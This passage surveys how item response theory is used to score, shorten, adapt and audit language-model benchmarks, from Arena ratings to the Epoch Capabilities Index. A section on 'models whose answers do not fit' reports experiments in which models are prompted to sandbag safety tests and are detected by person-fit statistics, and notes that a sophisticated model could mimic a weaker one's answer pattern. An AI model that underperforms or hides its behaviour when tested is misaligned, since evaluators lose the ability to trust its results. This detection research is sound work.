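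The crowding at the top also qualifies the claim that contests do not saturate. The scale has no ceiling, but voters can only reward differences they notice. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the text ranking in February 2026, has a rating of 1,503, one point above the much newer Claude Fable 5.2. Either the newer model is no better at everyday chat, or users' prompts are too easy to reveal the difference. To address this, Arena also ranks models on harder prompts. Its Expert category, introduced in November 2025, keeps only the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specific knowledge and deepest reasoning, and Arena reports that these separate the models more sharply.

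## The case for modelling each test question

Arena's Expert category relies on some prompts separating AI models better than others. Researchers who use item response theory on benchmarks apply the same idea to individual questions. A question doesn't help to rank models if they all answer it correctly, or if strong and weak models get it right equally often, yet plain accuracy gives it as much weight as the most informative questions. These researchers want to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination, use the estimates in scoring, and stop asking questions that provide little information.

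Questions within one benchmark do differ this much. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted 2PL curves to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Questions on high school government and politics had, on average, about 12 times the discrimination of questions on high school mathematics, though this ratio is rough because each subject had its own ability scale. The fitted curve was flat for 121 of the 270 mathematics questions, meaning that higher-ability models were no more likely to answer them correctly.

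Language researchers began using this approach about ten years ago. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016), by John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu, adopted the standard procedure from educational testing, which is to fit a curve to each question, check local independence and the fit of each curve, drop the questions that fail, and keep the rest as a measurement scale. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues proposed leaderboards that estimate the skill of systems and the difficulty of questions together. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) used the answers of 18 language models to compare 29 datasets. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was among the best at separating the strongest models of the time, while the older datasets SNLI and MNLI seemed saturated.

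### Estimating thousands of curves from few models

AI benchmarks tend to have many questions and few test-takers, whereas a school test may have fifty questions and thousands of pupils. A 2PL fit to MMLU has 28,084 question parameters, two for each question. If 102 models have taken the test, each pair must be estimated from only 102 answers. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the question parameters shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test-takers, so halving it takes four times as many models. Asking the same models again reduces the noise in their answers but adds no new test-takers.

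With so few answers per question, maximum likelihood often has no sensible solution. A question that every model gets right has no finite best-fitting difficulty, just as an unbeaten player has no finite rating. If every model above a certain ability gets the question right and every model below it gets it wrong, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. A nearly flat curve can make the difficulty extreme. If a model of ability 0 has a 30% chance of a right answer and the discrimination is 0.01, the difficulty is about 85, because that is the ability at which the curve reaches 50%. With a discrimination of 0.02, it would be about 42. Takayama and Shimizu warn that one such question can dominate a subject's average difficulty.

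The usual remedy is a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the answers. Suppose ten models of ability 0 all get a question of discrimination 1 right, and the prior for its difficulty is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives a curve with a finite peak, where

b = −10 / (1 + e^−b)

and the solution is b = −1.63. If 100 such models all get it right, the peak moves to −3.36, because the prior counts for less as evidence accumulates. Statisticians call this peak the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The analyst doesn't have to guess how wide the prior should be. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, gave the abilities and question parameters bell-curve priors, then put further priors on the means and widths of those curves. The whole benchmark then determines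 how strongly the fit pulls an odd question towards the rest.

A MAP estimate gives only the most probable value. To describe the uncertainty too, Maia Polo and colleagues used variational inference, which approximates the combined result of prior and data with simple distributions, adjusting their centres and widths for the closest match. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) instead used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many samples from the combined distribution. Variational inference can be less accurate. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmarks with known parameters and found that the variational package py-irt recovered those parameters much less accurately than the other methods they tried.

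Qu and colleagues' own method is majorization-minimization. The function to minimise, the negative log-likelihood, has an awkward shape, so the method lays a quadratic bowl over it that touches it at the current estimates and lies on or above it everywhere else. Moving downhill in the bowl can never make the fit worse. The method then lays a new bowl at the new estimates and repeats. In practice, each round computes a target for every cell of the response matrix,

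target = current logit + 4 × (result − predicted chance)

and fits abilities, discriminations and difficulties to these targets in turn by least squares, keeping every discrimination at zero or above. The 4 is there because the curvature of the logistic loss never exceeds 1/4. The term in brackets is the same surprise that drives an Elo update.

On six benchmarks with 2,211 models and between 541 and 12,032 questions, this method was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. The widely used package mirt, which alternates between averaging over the abilities and re-estimating the question parameters, failed to converge on four of the six. However, the method has no prior, and its convergence proof assumes that the estimates stay within bounds, so a question that every model got right still needs a prior or a cap.

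### How much one question reveals

Once the question parameters are known, a new model's ability is the only number left to estimate. For one answer y, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the log-likelihood rises with ability at the rate a(y − p). At the true ability this slope averages zero, and its variance is the item information. For the 2PL,

I(θ) = a²p(1 − p)

Under local independence, information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√(total information). A question of discrimination a provides the most information, a²/4, when the model has an even chance of answering correctly, and almost none when the model is nearly certain to be right or wrong. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of about 11.1, which takes 45 perfectly matched questions of discrimination 1, or 12 of discrimination 2.

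A computerised adaptive test uses this formula to choose each question. It gives the question with the most information at the current ability estimate, updates the estimate, and repeats until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose the answers so far put a model's ability at 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5, and three questions remain:

| Question | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Chance of a right answer | Information |
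|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 27% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 98% | 0.14 |

Question 1 matches the model's ability exactly and question 3 has the highest discrimination, but question 2 has by far the most information, so the test asks that one. Say the model gets it right. A standard error of 0.5 corresponds to information of 1/0.5² = 4, so the earlier answers pull the estimate back towards 0.5 with strength 4(θ − 0.5). The new answer pulls it upwards with strength 2(1 − p). The two balance when

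4(θ − 0.5) = 2(1 − p)

and, since p itself depends on θ, the solution is θ = 0.80, where p is 0.40. At that ability the question's information is 4 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.96. The total is 4.96 and the new standard error is 1/√4.96, or 0.45.

A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to 0.39, with a standard error of 0.46. The right answer moved the estimate further because it was the less likely result. At the new estimate of 0.80, question 1 has information of 0.24 and question 3 has 0.07, so question 1 comes next.

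### Short fixed tests

Researchers first used these fits on language models to shorten benchmarks, giving every model the same reduced set of questions. Maia Polo and colleagues used the records of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models on six benchmarks with about 29,000 questions. They calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested on the rest. Their method groups questions with similar fitted parameters into clusters, keeps one question per cluster, and weights it by the cluster's size to estimate a model's accuracy. It then makes a second estimate by using the fitted curves to predict the model's results on the omitted questions, and combines the two.

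With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the estimated accuracy of the newest models was off by 1.9 percentage points on average. With 100 questions from each dataset, the error on the other benchmarks was also about 2 points. The error was only slightly larger for models specialised in fields such as biology or finance, but estimates from clusters based on the raw pattern of right and wrong answers were noticeably worse for these models.

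Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, used the same six benchmarks but with records from more than 5,000 models. They removed questions that nearly every model got right or that had no relation to the total score, cut each benchmark to 350 questions, and fitted item response models to those. They then divided the ability range into bands and kept the most informative question in each, which guarantees questions suited to both weak and strong models. This left 858 of the original 28,632 questions. From these they reconstructed each benchmark's score with a typical (root mean square) error of 1.24 points, and the average over all six with an error of 0.58 points.

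Most of this saving comes from the redundancy of the benchmarks rather than from item response theory. The best of 10,000 random selections of the same size reconstructed the overall average with an error of 0.80 points, and random samples of 200 questions or fewer from a single benchmark typically had errors under 3 points. Careful selection removes part of the remaining error, and that reduction can matter because many models on a leaderboard are less than a point apart.

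Kipnis and colleagues doubt that 395 AI models are enough to fit the item response model in *tinyBenchmarks*, which allowed up to 15 separate abilities. Their own item response model used one ability per benchmark. The doubt is reasonable if someone wants to interpret the parameters, but Maia Polo and colleagues used them to predict scores, and the predictions remained accurate for AI models outside the calibration set. The 5,000 AI models that Kipnis and colleagues used also provide less information than 5,000 unrelated models would, because many are fine-tuned versions of one another. Kipnis and colleagues concede that in the extreme this is like analysing a test taken by several batches of clones.

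A short public test is also easy to train for. When Kipnis and colleagues fine-tuned three small Llama models on metabench's questions, the models' scores on those questions rose by 6 to 8 points. They gained only 2.0, 3.3 and 0.4 points on a second version with different questions.

### Adaptive tests for language models

A fixed short test has to serve weak and strong models alike. Hofmann and colleagues' Fluid Benchmarking picks questions for each model by the maximum-information rule. They fitted a separate 2PL to each of the six leaderboard benchmarks, using 102 models, and then followed six other language models through training, with 61 to 94 saved versions of each. To see whether the scores meant anything beyond the benchmark itself, they used a model's score on one test to predict its rank on another test of the same skill. They also measured how much scores jumped about from one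 saved version to the next, relative to the overall gain. Lower is better in every column:

| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, scored by accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, scored by fitted ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, scored by fitted ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

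With ten questions, scoring by ability instead of accuracy brought the predicted rank about six places closer to the true one, and adaptive selection brought it another four. With 500 questions, the two changes together gained less than one place, so the case for weighting questions is strongest for short tests. Adaptive selection also halved the fluctuation, even with 500 questions, which helps when monitoring a training run for progress. In the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions had stopped rising, but its fitted ability on adaptively chosen questions was still rising.

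These results address an earlier complaint that item response methods make scores noisier. Hofmann and colleagues found this was true of fixed short tests. Scores on the 100-question tinyBenchmarks fluctuated more than accuracy on 100 random questions (30.5 against 19.8), but scores on an adaptive test of the same length fluctuated less (6.1). The adaptive test is steadier partly because it avoids questions with wrong answer keys, which tend to have low discrimination.

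The number of questions needed to reach a set precision also varied, from around 20 early in one training run to over 80 midway. A fixed-length test therefore uses more questions than it needs at some stages and too few at others. The method does need fresh calibration as models improve, because it cannot rank the difficulty of questions that no calibration model answered correctly.

Work in 2026 has extended adaptive testing to other kinds of evaluation. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the maximum-information rule to safety tests. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, adapted the rule to tasks such as summarising and translating, where an answer gets a score between 0 and 1. They kept the logistic curve for the expected score μ and assumed that scores have variance kμ(1 − μ), where k measures the noise.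 The information they use is then μ(1 − μ)/k, which has the same form as for right-wrong answers, with 1/k in place of a².

Balkır and colleagues' adaptive test ranks several models at once and stops when confidence in the order of each pair of adjacent models reaches 95%, or when the budget runs out. They calibrated it on 17 models and used it to rank four others, repeating this with different groups of four. On average it used 87 questions in total, about 2% of the full test. They measured agreement with the full ranking by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The adaptive test averaged 0.75, which means that about seven pairs in eight were in the right order. Random questions averaged 0.62, and a fixed set of discriminating questions averaged 0.71.

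The fixed set did better than the adaptive test on four of the nine combinations of dataset and scoring method, so adaptivity isn't always worth the extra effort. The adaptive test's advantage was clearest on unfamiliar models. When the calibration models came from OpenAI, Meta and Google and the tested models came from other companies, the adaptive test averaged 0.76 and the fixed set 0.63. On a test of truthfulness, the fixed set ranked the new models in nearly reverse order.

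The adaptive test was right about 99% of the pairs it ordered, but it reported about half of all pairs as ties, compared with a quarter on the full data. The 2% also excludes calibration, which requires running many models on every question. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the savings make up for this after about 70 further evaluations.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, used an item response model to predict how AI models would do on tasks they had not attempted. This is harder than reproducing a benchmark score, and more useful for learning what a model can do elsewhere. They built the WILD dataset, which records the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, and calibrated the item response model on 55 of the models. Each of the other ten answered a few questions from some of the tasks,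 and the item response model then predicted its accuracy on 112 tasks from which it had answered no questions. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the models. After 16 adaptively chosen questions, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 questions by less than 6.

An error of 7 points is large next to the 2 points in *tinyBenchmarks*, but this prediction is much harder. Each score is also based on only 128 questions, so chance could account for up to about 3.5 points of the average error. The tasks were new to the tested models, but the calibration models had answered every question. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone can predict performance on a task that no model has tried. The fit used a general ability plus three narrower ones, and did better than a fit with a single ability.

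Krumdick and colleagues also point out that the number of questions is a poor measure of cost. One question about repairing data tables took GPT-4o 60 times as many tokens, the units of text that companies charge for, as one about world religions. Dividing each question's information by its expected token count cut the tokens needed for a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. The main analysis left out models that reason at length before answering. The savings would matter most for these models because they use far more tokens, and a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

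### From right-wrong answers to probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns a probability to each option. Right-or-wrong scoring counts a model as correct whether it gives the right option 90% or gives it 40% and each of the other three 20%. Takayama and Shimizu's method keeps this difference by using the usual log-likelihood for a single answer with y set to the probability the model gave the right option, instead of 1 or 0. The slope with respect to ability is still a(y − p), which averages zero at the true ability as long as the expected value of y is p, so y doesn't have to be 0 or 1. Right-or-wrong answers fit into the same sum, so models with either kind of record can share one ability scale. A fractional y varies less than a right-or-wrong score with the same mean, so the method estimates the standard errors from the observed variation, as Arena does for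 its votes.

Takayama and Shimizu ran simulations that started with 100 questions and 100 models that had only right-wrong answers. Adding 50 models with probabilities improved the estimates of the question parameters slightly more than adding 100 models with right-wrong answers. But adding right-wrong answers to a sample of probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives noisy and precise answers equal weight. The size of these effects depends on how noisy the simulated probabilities were, which they chose without calibrating it to real models.

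Takayama and Shimizu then combined MMLU records for 6,544 models. Most models had only probabilities, from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Another 57 had only right-wrong answers, from the HELM benchmark collection, and 22 had both. A mild penalty on extreme parameters kept the fit stable. For the 22 models with both, the right-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates than the probabilities did. This is probably mainly because the method assumes that the two kinds of record have the same expected value, and they don't. For example, a model that gives the right option a 60% probability on every question has an average probability of 60% but an accuracy of 100%. When they converted the probabilities to right-wrong answers by taking each model's most likely option, most of the gap in average scores closed.

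The joint fit included models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which only right-or-wrong scores were available, but it probably overestimates their abilities relative to the other models. This limits the method's use for current systems, because some companies don't release option probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers has no single probability to read off at the start.

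## Using item response models to find bad questions and unusual models

Analysts can also use item response models to find faulty benchmark questions and AI models that behave oddly. After fitting a curve to each question and estimating each model's ability, they can look for results that don't match the fit. A question that strong models miss more often than weak ones may have the wrong answer in its key. A model that misses easy questions but gets hard ones right may not be answering normally.

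### Questions that stronger models get wrong

Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is B, but the answer key lists C. A weak model that guesses at random matches the key 25% of the time. A strong model that picks B 94% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other options matches it only 2% of the time, so the chance of being marked correct falls as ability rises.

In the 2PL, such a question gets a negative discrimination, or a flat curve if the software doesn't allow negative values. In the 4PL, its ceiling d drops below its floor c. With c = 0.25 and d = 0.02, the curve falls from 25% to 2% even though the discrimination is positive.

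Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, prove that this pattern cannot occur in a Rasch model, except by chance. If a single ability drives every answer, more of it raises the chance of success on every question, so no two questions can be negatively correlated across models. The researchers ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other questions, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious in each. The experts found real flaws in up to 84% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. Some flaws were in the grading. On one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Such flaws can greatly affect rankings. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after the questions were revised.

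A question with a negative correlation may still be sound, because it may test a skill that the otherwise stronger models lack. The proof that a negative correlation indicates a bad question assumes that all the questions measure a single ability.

Evaluators can also find bad questions without an item response model. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) measured how often various statistics rank a randomly chosen bad question as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. On three AI benchmarks, 2PL discrimination did so 71%, 87% and 84% of the time, while a question's average correlation with the others did so 89%, 87% and 87% of the time. The paper's own statistic, which also allows for curved relationships, was about as good as the average correlation. None of these statistics shows whether the answer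 key, the wording or the grader is at fault, so a person still has to check the question.

### Comparing a ceiling of 1 with a ceiling of 0

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) built a more elaborate detector on the 4PL. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Three test science or mathematics. In the other four, each question is a prompt with two or more responses, one of which is marked as best in the answer key.

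They first removed 1,822 questions, mostly ones that every model answered identically. To keep bad questions from distorting the ability scale, they then estimated the models' abilities using only the 16,300 questions where models that answered correctly also tended to do well on similar questions. Finally, they held the abilities fixed and fitted a separate 4PL curve to each of the 19,164 remaining questions.

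The fitted ceilings alone made a poor ranking, because 12,357 of them were above 0.999. The fit could also settle on a poor solution. It gave one mislabelled question a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice more, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compared the average log-likelihood per model:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

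The curve can only rise or stay flat when d = 1, and can only fall or stay flat when d = 0. A positive Δℓ means a falling curve fits the answers better.

Suppose 50 weak models match the key 40% of the time and 50 strong models match it 10% of the time. A falling curve can fit both rates exactly, with an average log-likelihood of −0.499. The best-fitting rising curve is flat at 25%, with an average of −0.562. Δℓ is therefore 0.063. Over 100 models, this makes the observed answers about 560 times more probable under the falling curve.

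To check the flagged questions, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each key and judge whether the key was correct, wrong or a matter of taste. Leaving out matters of taste, these are the shares of the most suspicious questions that had wrong keys:

| Ranking method | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0 against ceiling of 1 | 98% | 95% |
| Misses by the ten ablest models | 89% | 91.5% |
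| Low correlation with accuracy on similar questions | 98% | 88% |
| Low ceiling in the ordinary 4PL fit | 95% | 87% |
| Misses by all models | 80% | 73.5% |
| Low discrimination in the 2PL | 95% | 72.5% |

The new method did best, but in a list of 200 questions it found only seven more wrong answer keys than a count of misses by the ten strongest models. Most of the signal comes from strong models disagreeing with the key. The new method also needs a large panel of models. Its precision in the top 100 fell to 90% with 29 models and to 71% with seven, below the 75% for a simple count of misses.

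The 95% figure is uncertain because GPT-5.4's judgements are not independent of the disagreement among strong models that the method detects. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 barely changed the ranking, but other strong models may share its mistakes. Land and Bikel also reviewed the most suspicious questions by hand, except those from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. They found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes judged an answer key correct when the choice of answer was a matter of taste.

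They assumed that every answer key in GPQA was correct, since experts had written and checked the questions. The method still flagged six of the 165 questions. Weak models answered these almost at random, while strong models tended to choose the same plausible wrong answer. If the keys are correct, a misconception shared by strong models produces the same pattern as a wrong key.

The method also can't assess questions that every model gets wrong, because the results don't vary between models. The removed questions included 27 of these. Land and Bikel checked them by hand and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be matters of taste.

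### Where the wrong labels came from

The most common errors came from mechanical rules for writing or checking the answer keys. Some questions in RM-Bench, for example, test whether a model prefers style to substance by pairing a correct but very short response with a longer one that contains a planted error. Sometimes the short response is useless. For instance, one prompt asks for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The response marked as better only restates the task in one sentence, while the one marked as worse contains working code.

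Other errors came from older benchmarks. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the solver must find how many they eat in 30 days. The answer key gives 150, but the correct answer is 240, which isn't among the options in the multiple-choice version.

Some questions have no single best answer. In another GSM8K problem, the first paid hour of a carriage ride costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". For three paid hours, the total is $75 if each later hour costs $30, or $105 if the price keeps doubling. The answer key gives $75, but most models answered $105.

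### A model that agreed with the wrong labels

Land and Bikel's panel included six reward models, which score responses and help train chatbots. A good reward model should often disagree with a wrong answer key. On the flagged questions in the preference benchmarks, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models.

This model may have seen the questions during training, since its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, some of which may overlap with the benchmarks. The developers may also have over-optimised it for these benchmarks by choosing training data or model versions that scored well on them. It could also have learned the same faulty labelling rules from other data.

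All three explanations predict that the model will choose the wrongly keyed answer, so we can't tell them apart from its responses. To do so, we would need the training data and a record of how the developers selected the model, and Skywork has not released the training data for this version. Unusual agreement with wrong keys is a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove contamination.

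### What eight safety benchmarks measure

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of item response models to AI safety tests so far. It tests 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions. An answer counts as "right" if it shows the behaviour that the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one or telling the truth.

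They fitted a 2PL to each benchmark, with priors to keep the discriminations stable. The 4PL never improved on the 2PL. On several benchmarks it fit worse than the simpler 3PL, which means the software had not found the best 4PL fit. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by fixing the abilities first and comparing two fixed ceilings.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then looked for patterns in the eight abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three as follows:

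| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC |

The statistical criteria gave different results on whether there are two factors or three, and the researchers consider it firmly established only that there are at least two. Contextual harm also correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

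OR-Bench-Hard, the reversed benchmark, rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and models that do well on HarmBench tend to do badly on it. A plain average of the eight scores can therefore rise when a model refuses more of everything. The average is also harder to estimate from a short test, because the opposing scores partly cancel. With 25 randomly chosen questions, the correlation between the estimated and full rankings was 0.65. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging raised the correlation to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of the question-selection methods achieved.

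Adaptive testing worked well on single benchmarks. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen questions estimated scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. They also produced rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks, using 97% to 99% fewer questions. The advantage over random selection shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 questions random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports that its adaptive test needed at least 80% fewer questions on every benchmark where it could reach a rank correlation of 0.90.

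### Models whose answers do not fit

A model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. On a safety test, it may instead hide its usual behaviour by acting more cautiously. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this second case, which they also call sandbagging.

Their main tool was a person-fit statistic, which measures how well one test-taker's pattern of answers matches the fitted curves. If X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the predicted chance of a right answer, the statistic is

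l_z = Σ (X − P) log(P/(1 − P)) / √(Σ P(1 − P) [log(P/(1 − P))]²)

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of five easy questions correctly and a 10% chance for each of five hard ones. If it gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, l_z is 1.05. If it gets three easy and two hard questions right, l_z is −3.16. Its Rasch ability estimate is the same in both cases because the total score is five. A strongly negative l_z means that the pattern of answers is improbable for a model of that ability.

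Analysts have often compared l_z with a standard normal curve. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) explains why this flags too few test-takers. Ability is estimated from the same answers, which makes the pattern look less unusual and narrows the spread of l_z. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the cut-off at −0.87, the value below which 10% of ordinary models fell, instead of the −1.28 given by the normal curve.

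They then used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some prompts applied to every question, some only to the model's weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. On 196 HarmBench questions, the person-fit statistic flagged these shares of the runs:

| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
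| Only in its weakest category | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every question | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Person-fit mostly misses runs in which a model is cautious on every question, because the answers then resemble those of a model that is always cautious. A second test, which compares the model's ability on 40 questions with an earlier estimate, flagged 84% of these runs. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind.

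A 10% false-alarm rate is high if sandbagging is rare. If one model in 50 were selectively cautious and the person-fit test caught 90% of them, about five of every six flagged models would be false alarms.

Unusual answer patterns can also arise without any intent to deceive. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Mistral 7B that differed by only 17 right answers out of 5,761. In a set of 250 questions about humorous names, one version was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. A preference for certain letters can make a model miss easy questions and get hard ones right.

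All the models in this experiment were following simple instructions, so the results apply only to naive sandbagging. A model trained to evade detection could be harder to catch. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a weaker one.

### Silent changes behind an API

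Customers usually reach AI models through an application programming interface (API) and can't see which model is answering, so they may not notice if the provider replaces or compresses it. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, 40-question ability tests could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The models in each of the remaining 41 pairs had similar abilities but still differed on at least 284 questions, so an auditor who has kept a model's earlier answers can compare them with new ones to check whether it is still the same model.

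To test such fingerprints, the researchers collected new answers to 500 questions from each of 16 API listings, which they counted as 14 distinct models. They identified 13 of the 14. The answers from two listings matched each other more closely than they matched either listing's own earlier answers, which suggests both listings served the same model.

One listing's scored results on TruthfulQA changed on 33.6% of questions within two months. The researchers expected only 2.0% to change from resampling, so they concluded that the listing's behaviour had changed. But the median listing's results differed on 25% of TruthfulQA questions across repeated collections, partly because the automatic scoring is sensitive to small changes in wording. The 33.6% is therefore weaker evidence of changed behaviour than it appears when compared with the 2.0% baseline. On Do-Not-Answer, which uses a more stable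 scorer, the median was only 2.8%, so a similar shift there would be much stronger evidence.

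## The case for one capability scale across benchmarks and years

A record of old answers is useful only while the test still separates stronger models from weaker ones. The research group Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems in March 2023, which left later models little room to improve. FrontierMath's problems, by contrast, are so hard that GPT-4o scored 0% on them in 2024. Researchers therefore can't use either test to compare the models of 2023 with those of 2025.

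Epoch AI applies item response theory to whole benchmarks, treating each one as a single item with its own difficulty and discrimination, and fits all the benchmarks and models together. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps individual tasks as the items but measures their difficulty by how long people take to do them. Both methods can produce comparable scores for two models that were never given the same test.

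### Linking tests through shared test-takers

Exam boards often link two tests by putting some of the same questions in both. AI evaluators can also link two tests by running some of the same models on both. Using the same test-takers works better with AI models than with pupils, because a model with fixed weights learns nothing from the first test that could help it on the second.

These scores come from an Epoch AI table in which no model has results for both GSM8K and FrontierMath. The middle benchmark, OTIS Mock AIME, imitates a mathematics competition for American high school students.

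| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – |
| GPT-5 (high) | – | 91% | 27% |

Suppose for simplicity that all three benchmarks have a discrimination of 1, so that the gap in logits between two models is the same on each. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini leads Llama 2-70B by 2.31 − 0.85 = 1.47 logits. On the mock competition, GPT-5 leads GPT-4o mini by 2.31 + 2.59 = 4.90 logits. GPT-5 is therefore about 6.4 logits above Llama 2-70B, although the two models have no test in common. With Llama 2-70B at zero, the difficulties are −0.85 for GSM8K, 4.05 for the mock competition and 7.36 for FrontierMath. The fit predicts that GPT-5 would get 99.9% on GSM8K and that Llama 2-70B would get 0.06% on FrontierMath.

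This uses the additivity of the Bradley–Terry model, with benchmarks in place of opponents, and the result depends on which models link the benchmarks. Five models in the table have scores on both GSM8K and the mock competition. Using each one alone as the link gives GPT-5 a lead over Llama 2-70B of between 6.2 and 8.5 logits. The largest value comes from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock competition. Scores near zero make poor links because the step from 1% to 2% is as large in logits as the step from 50% to 67%. A usable scale needs many linking models, preferably ones that score in the middle of both tests.

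### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their model is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), C is the ability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is the benchmark's slope. It is the 2PL formula, but it predicts a percentage score instead of the chance of one right answer.

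Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, after excluding models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They then chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a mild penalty on large values. To fix the zero and the unit of the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The fit uses no release dates or training costs, so nothing in it forces newer models to rank higher.

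The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are less reliable. When every model scores close to zero, all the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where a hard benchmark and an extremely hard one look alike. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates these difficulties.

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit. The purpose, according to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, is to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to let users compare models directly. The new version keeps the same curve for the expected score, μ, but also describes how far actual scores scatter around it. It uses a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, with

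standard deviation = 2s√(μ(1 − μ))

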